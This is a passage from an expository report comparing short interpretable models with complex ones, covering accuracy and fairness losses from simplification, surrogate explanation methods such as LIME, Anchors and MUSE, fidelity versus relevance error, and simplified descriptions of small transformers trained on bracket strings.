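One of the breast cancer formulas classifies a tumour as benign if its score for uniformity of cell size is at or below the median, or if its scores for bare nuclei and bland chromatin are both at or below their medians. The Colon formula usually needs only two of 5,997 yes/no features related to genes. That dataset has fewer than 100 cases, so the forest's three-point lead amounts to at most three cases.

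The loss was larger on harder data. For one split of a road safety dataset, the method produced a formula with three rules of four or five conditions each. The formula was right 73.2% of the time, while the complex classifiers averaged 83.2%. Jaakkola and colleagues report that this dataset and three others from the same benchmark were the most difficult for their method.

A benchmark's average accuracy gap therefore depends heavily on which datasets it includes. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) first tests single trees on smaller datasets, where they are a realistic choice. It then uses a benchmark of datasets on which simple models do poorly, for instance those where XGBoost does much better than a single tree. The average accuracy loss on either collection would poorly predict the loss on a new dataset.

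Tuning can also change which method is more accurate. Kraus and colleagues introduced a new kind of additive model and found that it could outperform explainable boosting machines, especially on small datasets. Billa and colleagues later found that explainable boosting machines were often better, and they attribute the difference to the earlier study's settings, which allowed explainable boosting machines no interactions between features. Similarly, a complex model with poor settings can overfit and make a simple model look better than it is. This is less of a worry for the formulas above, because Jaakkola and colleagues used more computing time to tune the complex models than to find the formulas.

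Model sizes are also difficult to compare fairly. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) counts the components of several kinds of model, including tuned boosted trees. It treats the counts as an order-of-magnitude comparison because one component may be a two-condition rule, a tree leaf or a single cell in a table of effects.

These results support Rudin's view for many small tables with yes/no outcomes, where a short formula loses at most a point or two of accuracy. They support Breiman's view for harder tables, where the loss can reach ten points, and for numerical outcomes, where small trees predict poorly even compared with other interpretable models.

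### Simplifying one equation in stages

When two models come from different methods, it is hard to tell why their accuracy differs. The simpler one may be less accurate because it uses fewer features, represents their values more coarsely, or was trained in a way that did not find a better version. Lumadjeng and colleagues separated some of these causes by starting with a fitted equation, such as the 42-feature loan formula, and removing one kind of information at a time.

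They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve (PR-AUC). Precision is the share of flagged loans that default, and recall is the share of all defaults that the model flags. Flagging more loans raises recall but usually lowers precision, and PR-AUC summarises precision over all levels of recall. Suppose two of ten loans default, and a model ranks them first and fourth by risk. Flagging only the top loan gives a precision of 1, and flagging the top four gives 2/4, so the PR-AUC, calculated as the average of the two, is 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of loans that default.

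The researchers made four simpler versions of each equation:

- **The pruned equation** keeps the features with the largest exponents, at their exact values, and drops the rest.
- **The directional rule** keeps the same features but replaces every exponent with 1 or −1, so only the direction of each effect remains.
- **The scorecard** turns each remaining feature into a yes/no condition, such as "utilization is above the median", and gives each condition between one and five points.
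- **The tally** uses the same conditions but counts them equally.

In the example scorecard, the exponents are 1.4 for credit utilization, −0.9 for months employed and −0.4 for age, which become five, three and one points. An applicant who has high utilization and a short time in work but is not young meets the first two conditions, and so gets eight points on the scorecard and two on the tally.

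The table gives PR-AUC, with fidelity to the full equation (Kendall's tau) in brackets. All figures are averages over five runs.

| Data | Random ranking | Full equation | Pruned | Directional | Scorecard | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | 0.101 | 0.886 | 0.885 (0.85) | 0.642 (0.57) | 0.329 (0.21) | 0.300 (0.20) |
| Account fraud | 0.094 | 0.647 | 0.647 (0.85) | 0.639 (0.83) | 0.333 (0.67) | 0.291 (0.66) |
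| Default | 0.221 | 0.380 | 0.377 (0.82) | 0.381 (0.74) | 0.303 (0.38) | 0.334 (0.53) |
| Card fraud | 0.002 | 0.677 | 0.675 (0.70) | 0.621 (0.61) | 0.018 (0.26) | 0.017 (0.41) |

Pruning appears to lose little accuracy, partly because the researchers kept as many features as they needed to stay within 0.01 of the full equation's PR-AUC on a separate set of cases. The number of features they needed is more informative. About seven of 42 were enough for the Loan data and three of 30 for card fraud, while the Default data needed ten to thirteen of 26.

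The researchers also enforced the limit during training by keeping only the largest exponents after every step. This selected the same features on three datasets and nearly the same ones on the fourth. PR-AUC was slightly higher, for example 0.691 instead of 0.675 for card fraud.

Dropping the size of each effect and keeping only its direction lowered accuracy sharply on the Loan data but not on the Default data. In one of the Loan equations, interest received has an exponent of 1.92 and outstanding principal has one of −0.12. The directional rule gives them equal weight, although the first exponent is 16 times as large in magnitude. Average PR-AUC on the Loan data fell from 0.885 with the full equations to 0.642 with the directional rules. On the Default data, where the useful information seems to be spread over many features, PR-AUC was 0.381 with the directional rule and 0.380 with the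 full equation.

The Default result shows that fidelity can fall without a loss in performance. The directional rule's tau of 0.744 means that, if there are no ties, the rule and the full equation disagree about which borrower is riskier in about 13% of pairs of borrowers. A bank could replace the equation with this rule without losing PR-AUC, but should not use the rule to describe the equation.

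### Predicting the loss of fidelity

An analyst can estimate the directional rule's fidelity before testing it. On a logarithmic scale, both the equation and the rule are weighted sums, so their correlation $\rho$ depends only on the exponents and on how the features vary together. If the $r$ features in the equation are uncorrelated and equally spread out on that scale, the correlation is

$$\rho=\frac{\sum_j|\beta_j|}{\sqrt{r\sum_j\beta_j^2}},$$

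where $\beta_j$ is the exponent of feature $j$. Equal exponents give a correlation of 1. Two features with exponents of 1.92 and −0.12 give 0.75.

For features with a roughly bell-shaped joint distribution, the formula $\tau=\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho$ converts the correlation into Kendall's tau. A correlation of 0.75 gives a tau of about 0.54, so removing the exponents would change the order of many pairs.

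On the Loan, Default and card fraud data, the researchers' general version of this calculation differed from the measured fidelity by 0.017 on average. It was much less reliable for account fraud, where the main features are small whole numbers and many cases have tied scores. In one run, a correlation of 0.973 implied a tau of about 0.85, but the measured tau was 0.44.

### Why yes/no conditions did so badly

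The scorecards and tallies lost the most, especially on card fraud. Much of that loss probably comes from cutting every feature at its median. A median cut puts about half of all transactions on each side, but only 0.17% of transactions are fraudulent. If three such conditions are independent, one transaction in eight meets all of them. Even if that group contained every fraud, precision would be only about 1.4%, which is close to the measured PR-AUC of 0.018.

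A cut-off that only a few extreme transactions exceed might do far better. Jaakkola and colleagues also cut features at the median, and their formula classified 95.9% of breast tumours correctly. Neither benign nor malignant tumours are rare in such data, so a cut near the middle can separate them. The scorecard results are therefore weak evidence against thresholds in general. Lumadjeng and colleagues used fixed cut-offs to isolate the effect of removing information, and say that their results do not show the best performance a scorecard could reach.

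More detailed points did not always help either. On the Default data, the tally did better than the scorecard in both PR-AUC and fidelity.

The researchers also checked whether the simplified scores could give reliable probabilities. After they adjusted the scores on separate cases, the average difference between predicted and observed rates was at most 1.6 percentage points. A difference that small is easy to achieve when the outcome is rare. A rule that gave every card transaction a 0.17% chance of fraud would achieve it without identifying any fraud.

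### What readers preferred

Lumadjeng and colleagues then showed the four simplified versions for the Loan and account fraud data to 36 people, who rated how easy each version was to understand and chose the one they would prefer to use in practice. They were not told how well any version predicted. The comparison by profession covers the 14 people with a background in finance or risk and the 20 AI researchers, but not the two who had neither background.

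| Preferred version | Finance and risk | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Directional rule | 57% | 18% |
| Scorecard or tally | 29% | 72% |
| Pruned equation | 14% | 10% |

Respondents rated all three worded versions as easier than the pruned equation. But when asked how a given feature condition affected the prediction, they answered correctly 92–100% of the time with every version, including the equation. The wording may have made the rules more pleasant to read without improving understanding, or the question may have been too easy to show a difference.

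The AI researchers surveyed mostly preferred scorecards and tallies, the versions that had lost the most predictive performance. They might have chosen differently if they had seen the performance figures. The researchers who ran the survey call it exploratory and note that it measured stated preferences instead of real decisions. They also studied only single-term equations, on four financial datasets. They measured losses relative to those equations, so any gap between the equations and a boosted tree would add to these losses.

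### Who bears the loss

An average loss in accuracy can hide large differences between groups. If a simpler model is one percentage point less accurate overall, and the whole loss falls on a tenth of the applicants, the model is ten points less accurate for that tenth.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, analyse how simplification can harm a disadvantaged group even if the model never uses group membership. They imagine an institution that ranks applicants by a predicted outcome and accepts those at the top. Their main assumptions are:

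- The full set of features determines the expected outcome, so group membership adds nothing once those features are known.
- One group is disadvantaged, which means that its members are less likely to have the feature values that go with good outcomes.
- A simple model ignores some of the features, and so gives the same score to applicants who differ on them.

Suppose 200 loan applicants all have a steady income, and 100 come from an advantaged group and 100 from a disadvantaged one. In both groups, applicants with a long credit history repay 95% of the time and those with a short one repay 75% of the time. A long history is more common in the advantaged group, where 80 people have one, than in the disadvantaged group, where 40 do. A simple model that uses only income predicts an 87% chance of repayment for each of the 200 applicants.

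The 40 disadvantaged applicants with a long history lose from this, because the model underestimates their chance of repaying by eight percentage points and they have no way to show that they are safer borrowers. Dropping credit history also gives the lender an incentive to discriminate if it knows each applicant's group. The advantaged applicants repay 91% of the time on average and the disadvantaged ones 83%, so group membership now helps to predict repayment, which it did not do when the model included credit history.

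Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, under their assumptions, simplification always creates such an incentive. They also prove that for every simple model there is a more complex one that is better for both the institution and the disadvantaged group. If the lender above has 40 loans to give, choosing at random among the 200 gives about 20 loans to the disadvantaged group, and 87% of the 40 are repaid. Giving all 40 to disadvantaged applicants with a long history doubles the group's loans and raises repayment to 95%.

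But that improvement depends on group membership, which a lender may not be allowed to use. Adding credit history to the model would also raise repayment to 95%, but if the lender chose at random among the 120 applicants with a long history, only about 13 loans would go to the disadvantaged group. So the theorem doesn't mean that every extra feature makes a model fairer.

The proof also compares simple models with the true relationship between features and outcomes, which no lender knows. With few cases and noisy outcomes, a more complex model may learn patterns that are not real and do worse for everyone. To find out whether a shorter model harms a particular group, a lender has to measure the model's errors separately for that group.

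## Short rules and sparse models as stand-ins for a complex model

A lender can also keep its complex model and use a short rule only as a surrogate to describe it. The lender's decisions stay just as accurate, but the rule may have low fidelity to the model and give applicants and auditors a false account of those decisions.

### How LIME explains one prediction

A model that no short formula can describe everywhere may still behave almost linearly near a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, used this idea in LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which needs only the model's outputs and works with any kind of model. For a case $x$ and a model $f$, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

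$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g).$$

The first term measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ near $x$, and the second measures how complex $g$ is. Ribeiro and colleagues mostly use linear formulas for $g$ and measure the mismatch by a weighted sum of squared differences:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

Here $D$ is the distance between $x$ and an artificial case $z$, and $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood. An artificial case at distance $\sigma$ counts 37% as much as one identical to $x$, and one at distance $2\sigma$ counts about 2% as much. The complexity term is zero for formulas with at most $K$ features and infinite for longer ones, so it only caps the number of features.

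To explain how a classifier labelled a piece of text, LIME takes five steps:

1. It lists the words in the text, even if the classifier itself uses less readable features.
2. It deletes random words to make several thousand variants of the text.
3. It runs the classifier on every variant and records the predicted probability.
4. It weights each variant by its similarity to the original.
5. It picks $K$ words with Lasso, a regression whose penalty pushes most weights to zero, and then refits the weights of those words alone.

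The last step is approximate because finding the best $K$ words exactly would take too long. For photographs, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words. On a laptop, LIME took under three seconds to explain one prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees using 5,000 variants, and about ten minutes to explain one from an image network.

A classifier trained to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of posts left out of training. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from post headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier would probably fail on posts from anywhere else, and an explanation of a few words was enough to reveal the problem.

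### What the neighbourhood changes

The stairway light from an earlier section shows how much a local explanation can gain. Suppose one switch is up and the other is down, so the light is on. We flip each switch independently with some probability to create artificial cases, and fit the best linear formula to the results. A common measure of fidelity for numerical outputs is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_z\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2}{\sum_z\big(f(z)-\bar f\,\big)^2},$$

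where $\bar f$ is the model's average output. A perfect imitation scores 1, and a formula that does no better than always predicting the average scores 0.

| Chance of flipping each switch | $R^2$ of the best linear formula |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.53 |
| 10% | 0.78 |

When each switch has a 10% chance of being flipped, the formula gives 0.98 with neither switch flipped and 0.18 with one flipped, close to the true values of 1 and 0. With both flipped, the light is on again, so the true value is 1, but the formula gives −0.62. Only 1% of the artificial cases have both switches flipped, but the error is large enough to account for about four-fifths of the gap between 0.78 and a perfect score.

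The width of the neighbourhood can also change which features the explanation contains. Suppose a model approves anyone who earns over $50,000, and an applicant earns $70,000. If the artificial applicants all earn between $60,000 and $80,000, the model approves all of them, and income gets no weight. If some earn $30,000, income gets a positive weight. Each explanation is faithful to its own neighbourhood, but an applicant who sees only the weights cannot tell which neighbourhood they describe.

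Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. First, the parts that LIME switches on and off may not be able to explain the prediction. For example, no set of image patches can explain a model that labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tone. Second, if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, no linear formula will be faithful. They suggest measuring fidelity on the artificial cases and showing the result to the user.

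### Rules that state where they apply

In 2018 the same three researchers proposed Anchors, which replaces LIME's weights with a rule. An anchor is a set of conditions, all true of the case $x$, under which the model nearly always gives the same prediction as it does for $x$. Two numbers describe an anchor $A$:

$$\text{precision}(A)=\Pr\big[f(z)=f(x)\mid z\text{ satisfies }A\big],\qquad \text{coverage}(A)=\Pr\big[z\text{ satisfies }A\big].$$

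The program starts with no conditions and adds one at a time. It keeps several promising rules as it goes and estimates their precision from artificial cases. It stops when a rule passes a chosen precision, such as 95%, and gives priority to rules with wide coverage. In the researchers' user study, people who saw anchors predicted the model's output more precisely, and with less effort, than people who saw linear explanations.

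A rule that includes every feature of the case has a precision of 100%. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) point out that Anchors therefore doesn't guarantee short rules. Accepting a few exceptions can make a rule shorter and more widely applicable. In their invented example of an approved loan, guaranteeing approval takes six conditions, on account age, citizenship, income, debt, credit history and employment. Two of the six, an income of at least 65,000 and debt payments of at most 30% of income, leave a 2% chance of refusal. If each condition held independently for half of all applicants, the six conditions would cover 1.6% of applicants and the two would cover 25%.

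Anchors explains one case at a time, so understanding a whole model would require many explanations. BETA (2017) and its successor MUSE instead divide the inputs into regions and give a small rule set for each. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) describes MUSE, whose explanations have two levels. An outer condition might select patients who smoke and do not exercise, and the inner rules would then describe when the model predicts depression for them. Users can choose the features in the outer conditions, so a doctor interested in smoking and exercise can see how the model's behaviour varies with them.

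MUSE searches for rules that agree with the model, cover most cases, rarely overlap and contain few conditions. The researchers also set fixed caps of 20 rules, five regions and seven conditions at each level. The search is guaranteed to reach at least about a fifth of the best possible score, a far weaker guarantee than CORELS's proof of optimality.

MUSE's rules, which averaged ten conditions, gave the same prediction as a five-layer neural network for about 80% of patients in a depression dataset. Ten conditions is short only compared with the rules from competing methods, which needed at least 20 conditions each to match the network as often.

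Lakkaraju and colleagues then asked 33 people questions about the network's behaviour, such as whether a 65-year-old woman was certain to be labelled healthy. Each person saw one type of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160 |
| Interpretable decision sets | 89.2% | 231 |
| Bayesian rule lists | 83.7% | 369 |

A further 11 people saw MUSE explanations whose outer conditions matched the question, and they were correct 98.3% of the time in about 78 seconds. But the researchers marked answers by whether they matched the explanation, not the network. Someone who perfectly applied an explanation with 80% fidelity would get full marks and still be wrong about the network for a fifth of patients. The experiment shows that people can read these rules, but it didn't test whether they understand the network.

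The researchers had also planned to test LIME this way, but trial participants found the questions almost impossible to answer because LIME does not specify where each formula applies. *Equi-explanation Maps* (Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan, 2022) addresses this by giving linear explanations explicit boundaries. The method computes local explanations at the corners of a box of inputs and splits the box if they differ too much. It then merges boxes with similar explanations into regions and gives each region one set of weights. In the paper's example, a heart disease model with three features has four regions. One region consists of three separate boxes, each with its own range of ages, cholesterol levels and heart readings, so describing where an explanation applies can take more words than the explanation itself.

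### How fidelity grows with size

Most of these methods return one explanation of a chosen size. Szepannek's explanation groves come in many sizes, so an analyst can see how much each extra rule improves fidelity. The method starts with the model's average prediction and adds one single-feature threshold at a time. Each new threshold raises or lowers the prediction on either side to remove as much of the remaining mismatch with the model's predictions as possible. Szepannek measures fidelity with the same formula as $R^2$ and calls it the "degree of explanation".

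A sine wave is a simple test. Over one full cycle, it averages $2/\pi$, or about 0.64, in the first half and −0.64 in the second. A single threshold in the middle, predicting 0.64 on one side and −0.64 on the other, has an $R^2$ of $8/\pi^2$, or about 0.81. Szepannek counts this as two rules, one for each side. The rules don't show that the function is a curve, though a reader who saw only the score might think they describe it almost completely. A version with 65 rules has an $R^2$ of 0.99, although the word "sine" is enough to describe the function to a mathematician.

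For a random forest that predicts Boston house prices with 500 trees and 80,331 splits, the results were as follows.

| Rules | Degree of explanation | Typical error, as a share of the spread of the forest's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.84 | 40% |
| fewer than 20 | about 0.90 | about 32% |
| more than 80 | 0.95 | 22% |

The last column is the square root of one minus the score. It makes the six-rule version look less impressive, because a score of 0.84 leaves errors 40% as large as those from always guessing the forest's average. Extra rules help slowly, since going from under 20 to over 80 reduces the typical error by only about a third. Szepannek's demonstration uses the same 506 districts to train the forest and fit the groves, so fidelity in other places could be lower.

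Beyond some point, adding rules may not help. Each rule uses a single feature and the program adds the rules' effects together, so a grove cannot reproduce interactions such as the one between the two light switches. If the forest relies on interactions, some mismatch will remain however many rules the grove has.

### Explaining only the confident predictions

A yes/no surrogate depends on where the analyst sets the cut-off between yes and no. With a cut-off of 50%, the surrogate has to treat a patient with a 51% predicted risk of diabetes the same as one with a 95% predicted risk. *Explaining Confident Black-Box Predictions* (Yao, Levi and colleagues, 2025) avoids the cut-off by looking for short rules that pick out the cases the model ranks highest.

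They rank $N$ cases from 1, for the lowest predicted risk, to $N$, for the highest. If $S$ is the set of cases that satisfy at least one rule, the average black-box ranking, or ABBR, is

$$\text{ABBR}=\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n\in S}n.$$

The explanation's support is the share of all cases in $S$. In the paper's example, five of 20 patients satisfy the rules, with ranks 14, 15, 16, 18 and 20, so the support is 0.25 and the ABBR is $16.6/20=0.83$. ABBR also equals the share of selected patients whom the model would label "yes", averaged over every possible cut-off. For example, the patient ranked 14 would be labelled "yes" at 14 of the 20 cut-offs.

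The program collects candidate rules, for instance from the trees of a random forest, and discards the weak ones. It builds a starting set greedily and then repeatedly swaps rules in and out, sometimes accepting a worse set to avoid getting stuck. The result is a DNF in the terms used earlier, because any one satisfied rule is enough for a positive prediction and the order of the rules has no effect, though Yao and colleagues call it a rule list.

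On six datasets from areas such as health care, criminal justice and finance, lists of at most five rules came within 7.4% of the best ABBR that any explanation could achieve. In the 20-patient example, the five patients with the highest predicted risk have ranks 16 to 20 and an ABBR of 0.90. The example's rules select three of them, plus the sixth and seventh, for an ABBR of 0.83. This is 7.8% below the best, slightly more than the reported gap. But picking five patients at random would give an average ABBR of 0.525, which is only 42% below the best, so the 7.8% gap is nearly a fifth of the distance between random and perfect selection. Five rules can describe a model's most confident predictions well, though not quite as well as the 7.4% figure suggests.

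Yao and colleagues also tried checklists, which make a prediction when at least a certain number of conditions are met. One predicts diabetes for patients who meet at least three of four conditions: age over 60, a body mass index over 30, high blood pressure and little exercise. Ordinary rules would need four rules with three conditions each to express this. Checklists scored slightly lower than rule lists but are easier to remember.

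A high ABBR leaves a lot of the model undescribed. In the example, two of the five highest-risk patients satisfy none of the rules, so a patient who satisfies none cannot conclude that the model rates them as low risk.

### Deeper networks are harder to imitate

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, tested how well local surrogates imitate a neural network with four hidden layers. They compared LIME's usual linear formula with an ordinary decision tree and with their own surrogate, a tree with gradual thresholds instead of hard ones. The table gives the average $R^2$ on artificial cases for five of their eight datasets.

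| Dataset | Linear formula | Decision tree | Tree with gradual thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Ames house prices | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Breast cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| California house prices | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 |

Neither standard surrogate is reliably better. The linear formula approximated the network well for diabetes and Ames house prices, but the tree was far better for California house prices, so an analyst has to measure fidelity for each new model before choosing between them.

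The researchers then trained networks with more and more hidden layers. Fidelity fell most steeply for linear formulas, while for ordinary trees it levelled off or fell after two or three layers. The paper reports that the linear score was often below 0.2 with three or more layers. That may exaggerate the fall, because no dataset had an average linear score below 0.24 in the main comparison, which used four layers. Depth also matters less than the task in some cases. For example, the four-layer network for diabetes was still nearly linear around individual patients.

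Repeating the explanation does not reveal a poor fit, because a formula too rigid to fit the network tends to be wrong in the same way every time. For California house prices, linear explanations from repeated runs were almost identical, with an average similarity of 0.999 out of 1, but their $R^2$ was only 0.30.

The tree with gradual thresholds had higher fidelity than an ordinary tree on all five datasets, but it is harder to read. In an ordinary tree, each case follows a single path, and that path is the explanation. With gradual thresholds, every leaf contributes to every prediction. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos consider their trees interpretable because a user can still trace the main path, but they did not test this on people.

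### Faithful on average, wrong where it applies

Even a high fidelity score can hide serious mistakes, because it averages over many cases and most explanations are about only some of them. Suppose a surrogate predicts that a lender's model approves applicants who meet three conditions and refuses everyone else. Of 800 applicants, 100 meet all three conditions. The table shows how well the surrogate would match the models of two different lenders.

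| | Model's decisions on the 100 who meet the conditions | Model's decisions on the other 700 | Fidelity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A | 60 approved, 40 refused | all refused | 95% | 60% |
| Lender B | all approved | 200 approved, 500 refused | 75% | 100% |

Lender A's surrogate has higher fidelity, but 40% of the applicants who meet its conditions are refused. Lender B's surrogate gives the wrong decision for a quarter of all applicants, but never for those who meet the conditions. Lender B's surrogate is clearly better for explaining an approval to one of these 100 people.

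Koriche and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of mistake. Fidelity error is the average mismatch over all the cases sampled. Relevance error is how far the model's outputs differ from its prediction for the case being explained, among cases that the explanation treats as equivalent to it. For a yes/no rule, this is one minus the precision. They prove that an explanation with at most $k$ features, which reproduces the model's prediction exactly for the case in question, satisfies

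$$\text{relevance error}\;\le\;(1+e^{-\sigma})^k\times\text{fidelity error}.$$

In their work, $\sigma$ measures how closely the artificial cases cluster around the real one, so a larger value means a narrower neighbourhood (the opposite of $\sigma$ in LIME). The reasoning is simple. In the worst case, all the surrogate's mistakes fall among the cases that share the explained features, so the error rate there is the total error divided by that group's share of the cases. With three features and a fidelity error of 5%, the bound gives:

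| $\sigma$ | Chance that each feature stays the same | Share of cases that match all three features | Highest possible relevance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12.5% | 40% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% | 12.8% |
| 2 | 88% | 68% | 7.3% |

The first row matches lender A, where an eighth of applicants meet the conditions and all the mistakes occur among them. Narrowing the neighbourhood makes fidelity a much better guide to relevance, but the guarantee then covers only cases similar to the one explained. If a lender publishes the three conditions for all applicants to read, the first row applies again.

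The bound does not work in reverse. Lender B's surrogate has no relevance error but a large fidelity error, so a program that maximises fidelity can miss an excellent explanation. Koriche and colleagues maximise fidelity anyway, because finding the explanation with the lowest relevance error is intractable for neural networks, while sampling gives a good estimate of fidelity.

Their explanations are short weighted sums that add up exactly to the model's prediction, which LIME's formulas need not do. In one invented example, a low debt ratio takes three points off a borrower's interest rate and a short credit history adds eleven, giving the 8% the borrower pays. On 16 datasets, LIME sometimes had the lower fidelity error, but the new methods consistently had the lower relevance error. They were designed to keep that error low, so the comparison favours them, but it still shows that ranking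 explanations by fidelity can put them in the wrong order.

### One explanation in ten

In her 2019 paper against explaining black boxes, Rudin objects to surrogates in general. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time misdescribes it in one case out of ten, so she argues that people cannot trust the explanation, or trust the model based on it. Higher fidelity would not solve the problem, in her view, because a simple surrogate that was completely faithful could replace the model. She concludes that, for high-stakes decisions, people should use a model they can understand from the start.

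Defenders of local and partial explanations reply that an explanation only has to hold where someone uses it. An applicant wants to know about one decision, and a rule with 100% precision for that applicant's group is still true even though it omits everyone else. The credit rule at the start of the report, which held for all 700 past applicants it covered, is one such explanation. Rudin's dilemma also does not apply to it, because a rule that covers 7% of applicants cannot replace the model.

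This reply is convincing for rules with an explicit scope, provided someone has measured their precision within that scope. It is weaker for LIME, because users cannot see where the neighbourhood ends. It doesn't help with surrogates meant to describe the whole model, such as a MUSE explanation with 80% fidelity.

A lender can also catch some of the errors that worry Rudin by checking, before it sends an explanation, whether the surrogate gives the same answer as the model for that applicant. If the lender withholds the explanation when the answers differ, one applicant in ten would get no explanation instead of a false one. But a surrogate that gives the same answer as the model may still give the wrong reasons, and Rudin stresses that even a near-perfect imitation may use completely different features from the model.

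Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. ProPublica fitted a simple formula to its scores, found that race carried weight in the formula, and took this as evidence that COMPAS depended on race beyond age and criminal history. Rudin argues that COMPAS probably uses age in a non-linear way that the formula could not express. Race could then have gained weight in the formula by making up for the poor fit, even if COMPAS never used race.

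### Faithful rules that leave out the real reasons

The opposite mistake, omitting a feature the model does use, may be more dangerous because it makes a bad model look acceptable. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) showed in *"How do I fool you?"* that someone can do this deliberately. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, and generated rules that closely matched its predictions without mentioning either. People with legal knowledge were far more willing to trust the model after seeing these rules than after seeing rules that included race and gender.

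Correlated features make this possible. Suppose a model recommends detention for all 500 members of one group and release for all 500 members of another. One district has 480 people from the first group and 20 from the second. The rule "detain anyone from this district and release everyone else" agrees with the model on 960 of the 1,000 people, so its fidelity is 96%, though the model never uses the district. An objective like MUSE's would not prevent this. If an analyst removed group membership from the candidate conditions, the search would select the district instead, with nearly the same fidelity.

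This limits what we can conclude from a short explanation. LIME's list of header words was enough to show that the newsgroup classifier had a bad reason for its predictions, but a list without suspicious words would not have shown that its reasons were good.

An auditor with access to the model could change each person's group while keeping their district the same, and see whether the prediction changes. LIME's artificial cases work similarly, because they break the usual links between features. But a dishonest developer can evade this kind of test. Slack and colleagues (2020), cited by Koriche and colleagues, built models that detected artificial cases and gave harmless answers to them, while still discriminating against real people.

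An auditor can also detect the false rule from real cases, if they know which ones to examine. In the bail example, the district and the group imply different decisions for only 40 people, and the rule's fidelity among them is zero. These are the 20 members of the first group who live outside the district and the 20 members of the second group who live in it.

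## Simplified descriptions of neural networks

The surrogates in the previous section describe a model in terms of inputs with known meanings, such as income or age. Some researchers instead want to describe what happens inside a neural network. Restricting the view to a few original coordinates doesn't help there because the numbers inside a network, like the image and text data in the clustering tests, have no agreed meanings. Nobody can interpret a plot of two such numbers without first working out what they, or combinations of them, represent.

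### Axes without meanings

Most of this work studies transformers, the networks behind modern language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols, and represents each one by a list of numbers called a vector. Components called attention heads move information between tokens. Each head computes a query for the current token and a key for every token so far, and takes more information from the tokens whose keys match the query well. If $x_t$ and $x_i$ are the vectors of the current token and token $i$, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are weights that the head has learned, the match is

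$$(W_Qx_t)\cdot(W_Kx_i)=x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,x_i.$$

Rotating all of an attention head's queries and keys by the same angle leaves their dot products, and so the head's behavior, unchanged. Suppose a query is (5, 0) and a key is (2, 1), which gives a dot product of 10. One rotation turns them into (3, 4) and (0.4, 2.2), and the dot product is still 10. But someone who keeps only the first coordinate gets 10 before the rotation and 1.2 after it. The result of keeping only some coordinates therefore depends on which rotation training happened to produce.

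Each neuron's output passes through its own function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, so rotating a layer of neurons would change the predictions. But single neurons are usually hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that each neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, and that most seem to play many distinct roles. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them.

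Researchers start by looking for meaningful directions, which are weighted sums of the original coordinates. Mixing features usually makes an explanation harder to read when the data is a table of loan applications, but inside a network it may be the only way to get a readable explanation.

### Replacing a transformer's queries and keys

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a simplified description of a transformer still holds when the inputs change. They trained small transformers on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. After `( [ ]`, for example, the only closing bracket allowed is `)`. They scored the models on closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket. Each model had two layers, one attention head per layer, and vectors of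 32 numbers.

Plots of the internal vectors suggested that the models solved the task by computing the depth at each position (the number of brackets still open) in the first layer, then using it in the second layer to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

The researchers then simplified the second layer in three ways. In the first, they collected queries and keys from 1,000 training strings and used singular value decomposition to keep only a few of the directions along which these varied most. In the second, they sorted the queries and keys into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its nearest cluster. The third, one-hot attention, gave all of the head's attention to the best-matching token and needed no sample of data. The researchers left the rest of the model unchanged and measured each simplified version's fidelity to the original.

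| Test strings | Accuracy of the original | Fewer dimensions or clusters | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar structures, different bracket types | perfect | faithful | faithful |
| New structures | almost perfect | less faithful | faithful |
| Deeper nesting than in training | about 75% | less faithful | less faithful, slightly more accurate |

A simplified version of the model that kept only four of 32 dimensions agreed with the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar structures. On new structures, the original still predicted almost perfectly, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. Someone who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated the model. But on deeper nesting, a simplification that used one-hot attention made the model look slightly better than it was.

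The familiar strings were also short, with at most 30 brackets, so the researchers tested short and long strings with new structures separately. The simplified attention made errors on the short ones too, so length alone does not explain the gap.

### Why familiar inputs hide the loss

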